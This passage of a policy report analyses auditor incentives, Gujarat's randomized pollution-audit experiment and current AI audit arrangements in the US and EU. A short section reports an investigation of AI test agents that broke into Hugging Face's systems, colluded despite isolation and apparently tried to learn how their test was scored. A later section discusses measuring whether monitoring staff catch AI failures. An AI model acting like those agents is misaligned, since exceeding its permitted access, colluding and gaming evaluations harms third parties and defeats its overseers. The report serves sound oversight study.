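If only one quantity changes, the auditor becomes indifferent between approving and rejecting the overstated claim when the fees fall to $50,000, the chance of being caught reaches 20% or the penalty reaches $4 million. A fivefold increase in fines, to $5 million, might bankrupt a small audit firm, and the part of a fine that a firm cannot pay will not deter it.

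Delay weakens a penalty further. King notes that clients can pressure an auditor immediately, while damages for a bad audit are uncertain and may come years later. If the $1 million penalty came after ten years, an auditor that discounts future money by 8% a year would value the expected cost at about $23,000 instead of $50,000.

The insurer might not dismiss an auditor that refuses, but even with a 50% chance of dismissal, the expected loss of fees would be $100,000, twice the expected penalty. A refusal could also lose the firm other clients if other insurers heard about it and avoided the firm. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that rules in other fields commonly use a benchmark of 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees to judge whether it depends too heavily on one client. Capping each client's share of fees at that level would leave the $200,000 unchanged but make its loss easier to survive.

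The model assumes that the auditor has already found the overstatement. King's version also includes the cost of looking:

auditor's expected payoff = fee − cost of the audit − (chance of missing the fraud × chance of being held liable × damages)

A more suspicious auditor spends more on the audit and is more likely to find fraud. If the chance of liability is small, the auditor can save money by trusting the client and checking less. It then never has to decide whether to approve a claim it knows to be false. The insurer's auditor, for example, might accept a summary of the logs instead of asking for the full logs.

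Fines and lawsuits also have little effect on bias that auditors don't notice, because auditors who trust their own judgement see no reason to correct it. Audits that leave less to judgement could reduce that bias. For example, an auditor has much less room for interpretation when counting how many of 200 planted errors the handlers caught than when deciding whether their review was "meaningful".

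## Audit designs that produced more truthful reports

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to commission a private environmental audit every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Before 2009 the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told researchers that the reports were unreliable. The board then worked with four economists to redesign the audits and test the new version against the old one. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured both what the auditors reported and what they should have reported, which Short and colleagues could not do in their study of factory audits.

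### Safeguards that failed

The old system's formal rules were strict. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The board could decertify an auditor for an inaccurate report and void that auditor's reports on other plants.

Plants chose and paid their auditors, and hardly anyone checked the auditors' work. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, but plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, and some people in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (roughly $200). At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the required samples.

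Certification, rotation and the threat of losing a licence were therefore not enough to produce honest reports. Reports might have been even less honest without these safeguards, but the experiment cannot show this because every plant in it was subject to them.

### What the experiment changed

The experiment covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to use this type of auditor. Slightly under half, chosen at random, moved to a new system for 2009 and 2010, with four changes:

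- **Assignment.** The researchers drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- **Payment.** A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- **Backchecks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places again, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that each reading had a 20% chance of a backcheck, but the visits were unannounced.
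- **Pay for accuracy, in the second year only.** The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

The remaining plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, the colleges also ran backchecks at some of these plants, without using the results to reward or punish anyone. The researchers gave priority to plants whose auditors also worked under the new system, so the backchecked plants were not a fully random sample of those under the old system.

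### More truthful reports and less pollution

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (fine solids in boiler smoke), but the backchecks showed that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, where they would attract less attention than very low readings. Only 19% of backcheck readings fell in that range.

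Across all pollutants, about 56% of backcheck readings were within the legal limits, compared with about 85% of auditors' readings. The difference of 29 percentage points is the study's measure of false compliance. The new system reduced it by 23 points, or about 80%. Reweighting the data to account for the roughly 30% of plants that submitted no audit report in a given year lowered the estimated reduction to 19 points.

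Some false reporting survived. Under the new system, auditors still placed 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, against 14% of backcheck readings.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system. Standard deviations put different pollutants on a common scale. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network that carried out the study, gives the reduction as 28% and attributes it to both air and water pollutants. In the paper itself, only the fall in water pollution was statistically significant.

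A few very dirty plants strongly affect the average. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduced the effect to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers had reason to think the extreme readings were genuine, since the same plants had been breaking the rules for years, but the smaller figure is a useful lower estimate.

Nearly all of the improvement came from roughly the dirtiest fifth of readings, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. Truthful audits gave moderate offenders little reason to change because the regulator was much more likely to penalize the worst polluters severely. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where it found pollution above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases below one and a half times the limit.

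### Auditors who worked under both systems

Reports under the new system might have been more truthful because it attracted more honest auditors, rather than because it changed how auditors behaved. Random assignment of plants does not rule this out, because audit firms volunteered for the new work.

Some firms worked under both systems at once, nine of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second. Within the same firm, readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. This gap was larger than the overall difference of 15 points, so a better class of auditor cannot explain the result. Effects on a whole firm, such as higher income or knowing that researchers were watching, cannot easily explain it either, because they would have affected the firm's work at all its plants.

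Comparing each reading with its own backcheck gives less precise evidence. Within the same firm, the new system still does better on this comparison, but the p-value is 0.12, so a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in eight if the system had no effect.

An insurer may achieve little by replacing one reputable audit firm with another, because the same firm can report truthfully for one client and falsely for another in the same season.

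### Which part of the package worked

Nobody knows how much each of the four changes contributed. Every plant under the new system received all of them, because the sample was too small to test them separately.

Reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, with no such jump at the other plants. This suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, though the researchers did not randomise its timing. Auditors also reported more accurately at old-system plants soon after a backcheck at one of their clients, probably because they realised that someone might check those plants too.

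Higher pay alone probably achieved little. Duflo and colleagues estimated that honest work cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant, while average pay rose by only 21,000, so an auditor would still have earned more by inventing the readings. They cite similar evidence from hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where Di Tella and Schargrodsky found that higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

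The parts also reinforce each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win auditors business, even with backchecks. Without backchecks, a plant could bribe its randomly assigned auditor. A regulator that adopts only random assignment, the cheapest part, should therefore not expect the full 80% reduction.

### Gujarat's reform and India's 2025 rules

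According to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016), manufacturers in Gujarat asked the courts to abolish the audit programme, partly because the board had never acted on the audit reports. In 2010 the Gujarat High Court kept the audits and ordered the board to use them.

According to 3ie, which helped fund the research, the board approved changes to the audit programme in 2012 and in January 2015 issued a revised scheme that cited the study. Software introduced that March assigns auditors at random, so neither officials nor auditors can choose who audits a plant, and plants pay a fixed cost. J-PAL does not say whether backchecks and pay for accuracy continued, and it gives no later measurement of whether auditors kept reporting truthfully. The missing measurement is a serious gap because the experiment lasted only two years and backcheckers could eventually start colluding with auditors.

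The national government has adopted less of the design. On 29 August 2025 the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued the Environment Audit Rules, which create a national profession of registered environmental auditors. Rule 13 requires random assignment of auditors, but other rules refer to audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" (the company that owns the project), with no explanation of how that fits with random assignment.

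| Part of the Gujarat experiment | Environment Audit Rules 2025 |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | Required by rule 13, but other rules allow for assignment by the company |
| Flat fee from a central pool | Left to later guidelines |
| Random, unannounced backchecks | None; an agency monitors auditors' performance by unspecified means |
| Pay for accuracy | None |

The rules forbid auditors from having a financial interest in the company they audit or auditing their own earlier work, and the government can bar auditors who falsify data. The old Gujarat system also threatened dishonest auditors with losing their licence. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that the rules do not address the conflict of interest created by how auditors are paid.

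The outcome then depends on how the government applies the rules. In 2026 it chose the National Productivity Council to certify, register and monitor the auditors. Hindustan Times' *National Productivity Council to strengthen environmental compliance mechanisms* describes the Council as an autonomous body under the government department that promotes industry, with the commerce minister as its president. Mongabay India had quoted Debadityo Sinha of the think tank Vidhi Legal as warning that the agency could become "pliant to industry or government pressures" if it was not independent.

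State boards may also lack the staff to act on auditors' findings, since 5,671 of their 11,562 posts were vacant in March 2025. Yet private audits are becoming more important. Hindustan Times' *Indian govt amends environmental guidelines to slash industrial red tape* reports that amended guidelines now let registered auditors visit plants and verify compliance. According to Asianet Newsable's *Govt rolls out third-party environmental audits to curb illegal mining*, the environment minister has described the audits as mandatory.

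### More official inspections

The same researchers also tested more frequent inspections by the regulator as an alternative in Gujarat. They hired retired officials to make extra visits to a random half of the plants, roughly doubling inspections from two to four a year. In preliminary results from a separate report on the project, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), inspectors cited more plants for violations, but pollution did not fall significantly.

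The estimated reduction was about 0.1 standard deviations, so a small benefit remains possible. The researchers explain the weak result by noting that an inspection is still several steps away from a penalty. More visits from the regulator would similarly have little effect on the insurer if the visits rarely had consequences.

### Inspecting, rotating and punishing auditors

After a series of corporate frauds, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers the auditors of listed companies, inspects their work, investigates them and can fine them. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. The Act also restricted the other services auditors can sell to clients they audit, so any improvement since 2002 cannot be credited to the board's inspections alone.

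The board's inspectors mainly examine the auditor's files. A Gujarat backcheck repeated the measurement itself, which can expose an auditor who invented the numbers but kept perfect paperwork. File inspections also depend on auditors not knowing in advance which audits will be inspected. In 2019 KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, agreed to pay a $50 million penalty after former staff had obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect and altered work on some of them. Whoever selects the cases for a backcheck likewise has to keep the selection secret from the auditors.

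Mandatory rotation limits how long an auditor can keep a client. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, testified in favour of it before the 2002 Act, but Congress left it out. The factory study by Short and colleagues gives rotation some support, since auditors reported fewer violations when one of them had visited the factory before. Gujarat's three-year limit shows rotation's main weakness, which is that the departing auditor loses one client, but the next client is still free to choose an auditor known for leniency.

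Rotation is also expensive where an auditor needs months to understand the client. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases.

Liability deters false reports only if they are likely to be detected. Gujarat's auditors risked losing their whole business for a false report, but the regulator treated its review of the reports largely as a formality, so this was unlikely to happen. A larger fine would have made little difference until someone started repeating the auditors' measurements.

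### Letting users pay

When investors pay a rating agency, the agency has less reason to please the company it rates. The evidence comes mostly from credit ratings. Duflo and colleagues describe a study by Strobl and Xia (2011) that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. This is consistent with fees influencing the ratings, although the difference might also arise because large or complicated companies are harder to rate.

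Users who pay for an audit, like buyers of cheap carbon credits, do not always want the truth. Policyholders would want an accurate check of their insurer's claims review, but each has little reason to pay for it because one policyholder's payment would benefit all the others. A compulsory levy on insurers would fund the check without policyholders having to organise.

### Measuring directly

A regulator can sometimes rely less on auditors by measuring outcomes directly. In Surat, 344 factories had monitors that sent live readings of particulate emissions to the regulator. Half then joined a market for pollution permits and cut emissions by 20 to 30% compared with the others, according to J-PAL. Since both groups had monitors, the reduction came from the market, not the monitoring, though such a market needs the monitors' readings to work.

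Officials are now installing monitors on a large scale. The 2026 winter pollution plan for the Delhi region requires them at 2,354 industrial sites (Das, 2026, *Delhi targets 2,354 industries with tighter emission norms, APCD and OCEMS enforcement*). That number doesn't show how accurate the monitors will be.

Automatic measurement can be evaded too. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in millions of its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Gujarat's factories had a simpler way of knowing when they would be measured, because auditors arranged their visits in advance. A plant could switch on its filters just for that day.

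Satellites record forest clearing well and are harder for a landowner to tamper with, but they did not prevent carbon credit developers from inflating their baselines. The insurer's computer logs have a similar limit, since they record how long a file was open but not how well the handler reviewed it.

### Comparing the designs

| Design feature | Gaming it makes harder | Strength of the evidence | Main cost |
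|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Choosing a lenient auditor | Strong as part of the Gujarat package, unknown alone | Auditors must learn unfamiliar clients |
| Flat fee from a pool | Paying for a good result, or too little for real work | Strong as part of the package, unknown alone | A levy, and fees high enough to cover the work |
| Unannounced backchecks | Inventing or shading measurements | Strong as part of the package, with tentative signs of a separate effect | Repeating a share of the measurements |
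| Pay for accuracy | Careless or biased measurement | Moderate, from the jump in reported pollution when it began | No increase in average pay, but it requires backchecks |
| More official inspections | Hiding violations between visits | Randomised, with no significant fall in pollution in preliminary results | More inspectors |
| Inspecting auditors' files | Skipping audit work | Suggestive, and KPMG staff evaded it | A permanent oversight body |
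| Mandatory rotation | Long, friendly relationships | Weak, and insufficient in Gujarat | Repeatedly learning new clients |
| Liability or loss of licence | Knowingly approving false claims | Weak where nobody checks | Investigations and legal disputes |
| Payment by users | Pleasing the audited company | Suggestive, from credit ratings | Collecting money from many users |
| Monitors and satellites | Inventing readings | Good for forest clearing, mixed elsewhere | Equipment, and protection against tampering |

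Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated the total cost of the Gujarat package at $1,300 per plant, including the factories' spending on pollution equipment, and the benefits of cleaner air and water at $7,300. They warned that both figures rest on strong assumptions. Neither is much help in estimating what an audit of an insurer would cost.

### The auditor's choice under the new rules

In the earlier payoff model, the insurer's auditor stood to lose $200,000 in future fees by rejecting an overstated claim, while approving it carried a 5% chance of a $1 million penalty. Random assignment reduces the fees at stake to roughly zero, because the auditor's future work no longer depends on pleasing the current client. If a recheck always exposes an overstatement, adding a 20% chance of a recheck raises the chance of being caught from 5% to 24% (20% plus 5% of the remaining 80%).

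| Arrangement | Fees lost by refusing | Expected penalty for approving | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer chooses and pays | $200,000 | 5% × $1 million = $50,000 | Approve |
| Recheck only | $200,000 | 24% × $1 million = $240,000 | Refuse |
| Random assignment only | $0 | 5% × $1 million = $50,000 | Refuse |
| Both | $0 | 24% × $1 million = $240,000 | Refuse |

Either reform alone is barely enough in this example. If rechecks exposed half of the overstatements, the chance of being caught would be 14.5%, and an auditor facing only rechecks would go back to approving. With only random assignment, the insurer could persuade the auditor to approve by secretly paying anything above $50,000, but with both reforms it would have to offer more than $240,000.

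Rechecks are a greater threat to an auditor who habitually approves overstated claims. If each of ten such audits has a 20% chance of being rechecked, the chance that at least one is rechecked is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

Reports at plants under the new system showed more pollution even in the experiment's first year, when the researchers had announced no penalty. Auditors may have expected to lose their place in the scheme, or perhaps they had no client to please.

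### An audit of the insurer's reviewers

A regulator could combine these parts to test how well the invented insurer's handlers catch wrong denials. It would keep a list of qualified audit firms and draw one at random for each insurer. A firm that sells software or advice to an insurer could not audit it. Each assignment might last two years, because an auditor needs time to understand a claims system.

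Every insurer would pay into a central pool in proportion to the number of denials its AI proposes. The regulator would base the auditor's fee on the cost of the work. If the fee were too low, auditors would skip steps, as they did in Gujarat.

The auditor would run the seeded-error test by placing 200 wrong denials and 200 correct ones among the ordinary files over the year. These 400 files would add one ordinary day's work for the department. The auditor would also sample the logs to see how long handlers kept files open. Someone at the insurer would have to help insert the test files, so the auditor should record who knew about them, and nobody who manages the handlers should know.

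Each year a second team would recheck a random fifth of the audited insurers without notice, using its own set of 200 wrong denials. Suppose the auditor reports that handlers caught 65% of errors and the second team finds they caught only 40%. With 200 cases in each test, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about nine percentage points, so the auditor would have to explain the 25-point gap. The auditor's planted errors may have been too easy, or someone may have warned the handlers.

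Smaller gaps are less informative. Gujarat's bonus formula averaged the gaps over several pollutants, and the regulator could average them over all of an auditor's rechecked clients before deciding the auditor's pay. The regulator should also agree in advance on how difficult the planted errors will be, because otherwise an honest auditor who happens to choose easier cases will look dishonest.

Random assignment requires enough competent audit firms to draw from. If only two firms could audit AI claims systems, the insurer would get its preferred one half the time. The regulator could begin with a small staff of its own and recheck audits more often until more firms were available.

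The regulator would still have to decide what happens to an insurer with a poor result. If it acted only when handlers caught fewer than a fifth of the errors, the Gujarat results suggest that the worst insurers would improve but those whose handlers caught 40% would have little reason to.

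## How AI companies are audited, judged by the same criteria

Outside auditors already check some AI products, and new laws and voluntary agreements will bring in more auditors over the next two years. The Gujarat experiment suggests five questions about each arrangement: who chooses the auditor, who pays, who rechecks the auditor's work, what the public can read, and what happens after a bad finding. Only New York City's Local Law 144, on automated hiring tools, has been in force long enough to have a track record.

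### New York City's hiring audits

Under Local Law 144 an employer must publish a summary of each year's bias audit. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer can publish that figure and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The employer or the tool's vendor chooses and pays the auditor, who must have no financial interest in either company and must not have helped develop the tool.

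For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for audits by 391 employers. The students found published audits from 18 employers, fewer than 5% of the total, and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, since some may not have used such a tool and others may have decided the law did not cover theirs.

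In December 2025 the New York State comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement of the law. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. Applicants rarely know that software helped to reject them. Those who wanted to complain could have trouble, since three quarters of the comptroller's test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline went to the wrong place.

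The department had also examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible cases. These are not proven violations, but the gap shows how much a second review can change the result. The comptroller was testing the regulator, whereas the rechecks in Gujarat tested auditors. Neither the department nor the comptroller set out to repeat the auditors' calculations, so their reviews provide a lot of evidence about whether employers publish audits and very little about whether the published figures are right.

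### Illinois's annual audit of large developers

Illinois is the only American state to require independent audits of companies that develop frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The bill, SB 315, passed the state House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). It covers developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train a model with over 10²⁶ computing operations. Audits start in 2028.

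Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence and access to people who understand the safety of frontier models. But the developer hires an auditor every year and can replace one it finds too strict, so auditors still have reason to fear losing a client.

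The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. To protect its secrets, the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and forbid copying or taking notes. The Act doesn't assign anyone to recheck the audit, and these restrictions would make a recheck harder because the auditor might have few records to show afterwards.

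Illinois has better publication rules. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and describe and justify what it removed. The report has to explain the auditor's methods and disclose conflicts of interest.

The audit tests whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's main duties, which include following a safety framework that the developer writes itself. The Act lists topics the framework must address, but the developer decides what to promise on each. A developer with a vague framework will pass more easily, much as a forest project could pass by following a weak method for setting its baseline. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority.

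A critical report carries no penalty by itself, but it could help the state's attorney general show that the developer broke its framework or made a false statement. A court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million for such a violation, or up to $3 million for a repeat. For the smallest company the Act covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Safety staff can report violations to the attorney general with legal protection against retaliation, and their reports may be the closest thing Illinois has to a recheck.

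### California's rules for auditors

California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate AI auditors without requiring any company to hire one. The first (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) requires a state agency to decide by 1 January 2028 how it will designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. These organisations can charge market rates to the companies they assess, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency must also set procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for example over a conflict of interest.

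Each organisation will report annually on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding, but SB 813 does not require it to publish what it finds at particular companies. Companies still have a reason to buy an audit. If someone sues a company over harm from its AI system, an audit to a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. A company that expects lawsuits would therefore want an audit, and would prefer an auditor who is unlikely to find much.

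The second law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may offer audits covered by the law. They must avoid relationships that would impair their independence and cannot negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. Anyone can report misconduct, and the state can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

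Complaints may be as scarce as they were in New York, because the public may never see the audit reports. The auditor gives the report to the company, and the legislature's summary of the law mentions no duty to publish it. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the two laws are a first step towards future audit requirements. Lawmakers could still include publication and rechecks in those requirements.

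### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with President Trump. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the one-page document has four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that makes sure they work, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board.

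A bad finding therefore goes to the board of the company that hired the auditor. The committee reviews audit reports and enforces repairs. But Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Neither law firm lists publishing the auditor's report among the commitments.

Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, considers the Accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but sees open questions. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, is more specific, noting that the Accord doesn't define who may conduct an audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design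 its controls, or leave its biggest risks out of the audit. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance and would probably benefit from strict qualifications for auditors, but the carbon audits showed that her point about scope is a good one.

On 3 December the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to aim to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also have until 31 January to adopt minimum standards for their internal controls, so a company could appoint its auditor a month before settling the standards for the controls the auditor will examine.

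Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent evaluation. If it passes, developers might be able to follow it instead of the Illinois law, which accepts equivalent federal rules that require independent audits. The Accord wouldn't qualify, because it is voluntary.

### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. Anthropic has since partnered with the consulting company Accenture, whose AI unit, Faculty, will lead the work. RTTNews' *Anthropic, Accenture Partner To Advance Independent AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) reports that these "embedded evaluators" will have access similar to employees' and will see how the company trains models and decides to release them. Anthropic is also discussing a trial with METR, a non-profit that tests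 AI models.

Embedded evaluators could notice problems that a yearly visit would miss, such as staff skipping a safety check when a release is late. But their familiarity with the company is a drawback. Factory auditors reported fewer violations when one of them had visited the factory before, and an embedded evaluator is there every day. Accenture also has a business helping companies adopt Anthropic's models, so a quarrel with Anthropic could put more than its evaluation work at risk.

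Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation and oversight. The field has no settled standards for evaluators' access, reporting or funding. Anthropic has suggested that industry-wide or government-backed funds might eventually pay for evaluation. Such a fund would resemble Gujarat's central pool if someone other than the developer also assigned the evaluators. An industry-run pool might face legal obstacles, since Crowell & Moring warns that even the Accord signatories' meetings to set standards may raise antitrust concerns.

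### External evaluation under the EU code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories to its safety chapter commit to having qualified outside evaluators test any of their models that pose systemic risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Meta declined to sign when the code came out.

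The developer chooses the evaluators. It can do without them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 working days. The second exception makes sense while evaluators are scarce, but a developer could also fail to find them because it offers poor terms.

Developers send the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each model but have to publish only a summary, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. This is closer to a Gujarat backcheck than anything in the American arrangements, because the experts could repeat a test instead of reading about it. But the Commission decides when to use this power, and developers do not face a known chance of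 a recheck each year. A provider that violates the Act's rules for general-purpose models can face a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The five questions answered

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | Who rechecks the auditor? | What can the public read? | What follows a bad finding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employer or vendor | Employer or vendor | Nobody routinely | Summary of results | No duty under this law to change the tool |
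| Illinois, SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Developer | Developer | Nobody assigned | Summary and redacted report | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, if it reveals certain violations |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Company, if it wants an audit | Usually the company | State can investigate registered auditors | Details of auditors and their methods, but no required audit report | No set consequence for the company |
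| White House Accord | Company | Company | Nobody named | No listed duty to publish | Company's own board committee oversees repairs |
| Embedded evaluators | Developer, by agreement | Anthropic and Accenture both invest; no settled model for the field | No settled arrangement | No settled standard | Developer remains responsible |
| EU code of practice | Developer | Normally the developer | Commission can run its own evaluation | Summary, where necessary | Commission can demand changes and fine breaches of the AI Act |

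Every arrangement leaves the choice of auditor largely to the company being audited, even where the rules forbid tying the auditor's fee to the result. Adding random rechecks would probably improve these rules more than adding another clause about independence.

### METR's inquiry into OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR published an independent investigation on 26 August, the same day as reports by OpenAI and the research group Redwood Research. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

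An outsider could not have reached these findings from OpenAI's published documents. METR needed records of what the agents did and wrote, and as a non-profit it has no legal power to demand them, so its access depended on OpenAI's consent. An investigator in that position can check whether the records agree with one another, but cannot be sure that the company has supplied everything. METR's conclusion about motive is also less certain than its counts, because the reasoning an AI model writes down does not always reflect what caused its behaviour.

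The inquiry shows that outside experts can investigate quickly when a developer cooperates. METR published its report 37 days after OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers. The report contained findings embarrassing to OpenAI, so access on a company's terms does not always produce a flattering account. But Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack by then, and OpenAI had little chance of keeping it quiet. A developer might be less willing to let investigators in if nobody outside the company had noticed the incident.

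How long staff take to recognise that an AI system is out of control is a better measure of human oversight than whether the company has a monitoring team. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

### Developer-paid evaluators and audit-washing

Letting developers hire their own evaluators has practical advantages. Few people can test the most advanced models, and a regulator that assigned auditors from a general list might send an accountant who had never examined one. Developers can also hire evaluators quickly, while a public body may take months to appoint anyone. Developers are also more likely to show unreleased models and security arrangements to an evaluator they trust. If the alternative is no outside evaluation until a public system is ready, developer-paid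 evaluation is probably worth having.

The main objection, which Goodman and Trehu (2022) make in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, is that an inadequate audit, or one without clear standards, gives false assurance that a company complies with laws and norms. The company gets credit for accountability it hasn't earned. Such an audit can be worse than none if it makes customers or officials less vigilant. This matters more under California's rule on evidence in lawsuits, because a weak audit might help a company in court.

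The disagreement depends partly on how much readers can see. A narrow test does little harm when the evaluator publishes what it tested, what it left out and who paid, because readers can discount the result. The same test becomes audit-washing when the company announces only that it "passed an independent audit". Illinois's redacted reports should at least let outsiders spot some of these cases.

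The practical arguments also don't justify letting developers choose their evaluators. Developers need evaluators who are competent and can keep secrets, but a public body could assign them at random, as in the scheme outlined for the insurer, and let developers object to a conflict of interest or a security risk. Even while qualified evaluators are scarce, a second team could repeat part of each evaluation under the same security rules.

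### Which audits check human oversight

Most of these arrangements check either how a model behaves or whether a company follows its procedures. New York's auditors compare a hiring tool's results between groups but don't check whether recruiters question its scores. Evaluators under the EU code mainly test what a model can do and tends to do. SB 813 concerns the risks of an AI system or model and lets the organisations that assess those risks choose their methods.

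Illinois comes closer. The developer's framework must cover the risk that a model used inside the company gets around "oversight mechanisms", and the auditor must assess internal controls. An auditor could meet these requirements by confirming that a monitoring team exists and has a written procedure. The Accord goes further, since its auditor is supposed to assess whether monitoring and detection work, but its listed commitments don't define "work". Embedded evaluators have the best opportunity to watch people oversee AI, if their agreements allow them to report what they see.

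None of the six requires a figure for how often people catch an AI's mistakes. An auditor could measure this at a developer by adapting the insurer's seeded-error test. Suppose the auditor places 50 harmless simulations of dangerous behaviour among the records that the developer's safety staff monitor over a year, and the staff report 30 of them. The catch rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 74%. The auditor could also publish the median time before someone raised the alarm. Neither figure would need much redaction.

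Almost none of this would apply to the invented insurer. It does not develop frontier models, its claims software is not a hiring tool, and California would not require it to hire an auditor. If it bought its AI from a developer that had passed an Illinois audit, it could truthfully advertise "independently audited AI", even though the audit covered the developer's safety framework and nobody had checked whether a claims handler opened the file.

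## Penalising false claims: from DWS and Goldman Sachs to AI

None of those audits covers the insurer, but a regulator could still punish it for a false statement. Between 2022 and 2025, authorities in the United States, Germany and Australia penalised fund managers that had overstated how much they considered ESG matters. In several of these cases, the authorities had to establish whether employees had done the checks that the company described. A regulator would have to establish the same about the insurer's claims handlers.

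### What the US regulator had to prove

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought its cases mainly under the Investment Advisers Act, which prohibits fund managers from misleading clients. The SEC's rules under the Act also require managers to adopt and follow written procedures designed to prevent violations. The Act doesn't require them to choose sustainable investments.

The SEC did not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive, because simple negligence is enough for the charges it used, as Fike, Carter and Peloso explain in *SEC Charges Investment Advisor with ESG Disclosure Violations*. A manager can therefore break the law while believing that its staff are keeping its promises. The US managers all settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, so no court tested the evidence.

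### Goldman Sachs and the late questionnaires

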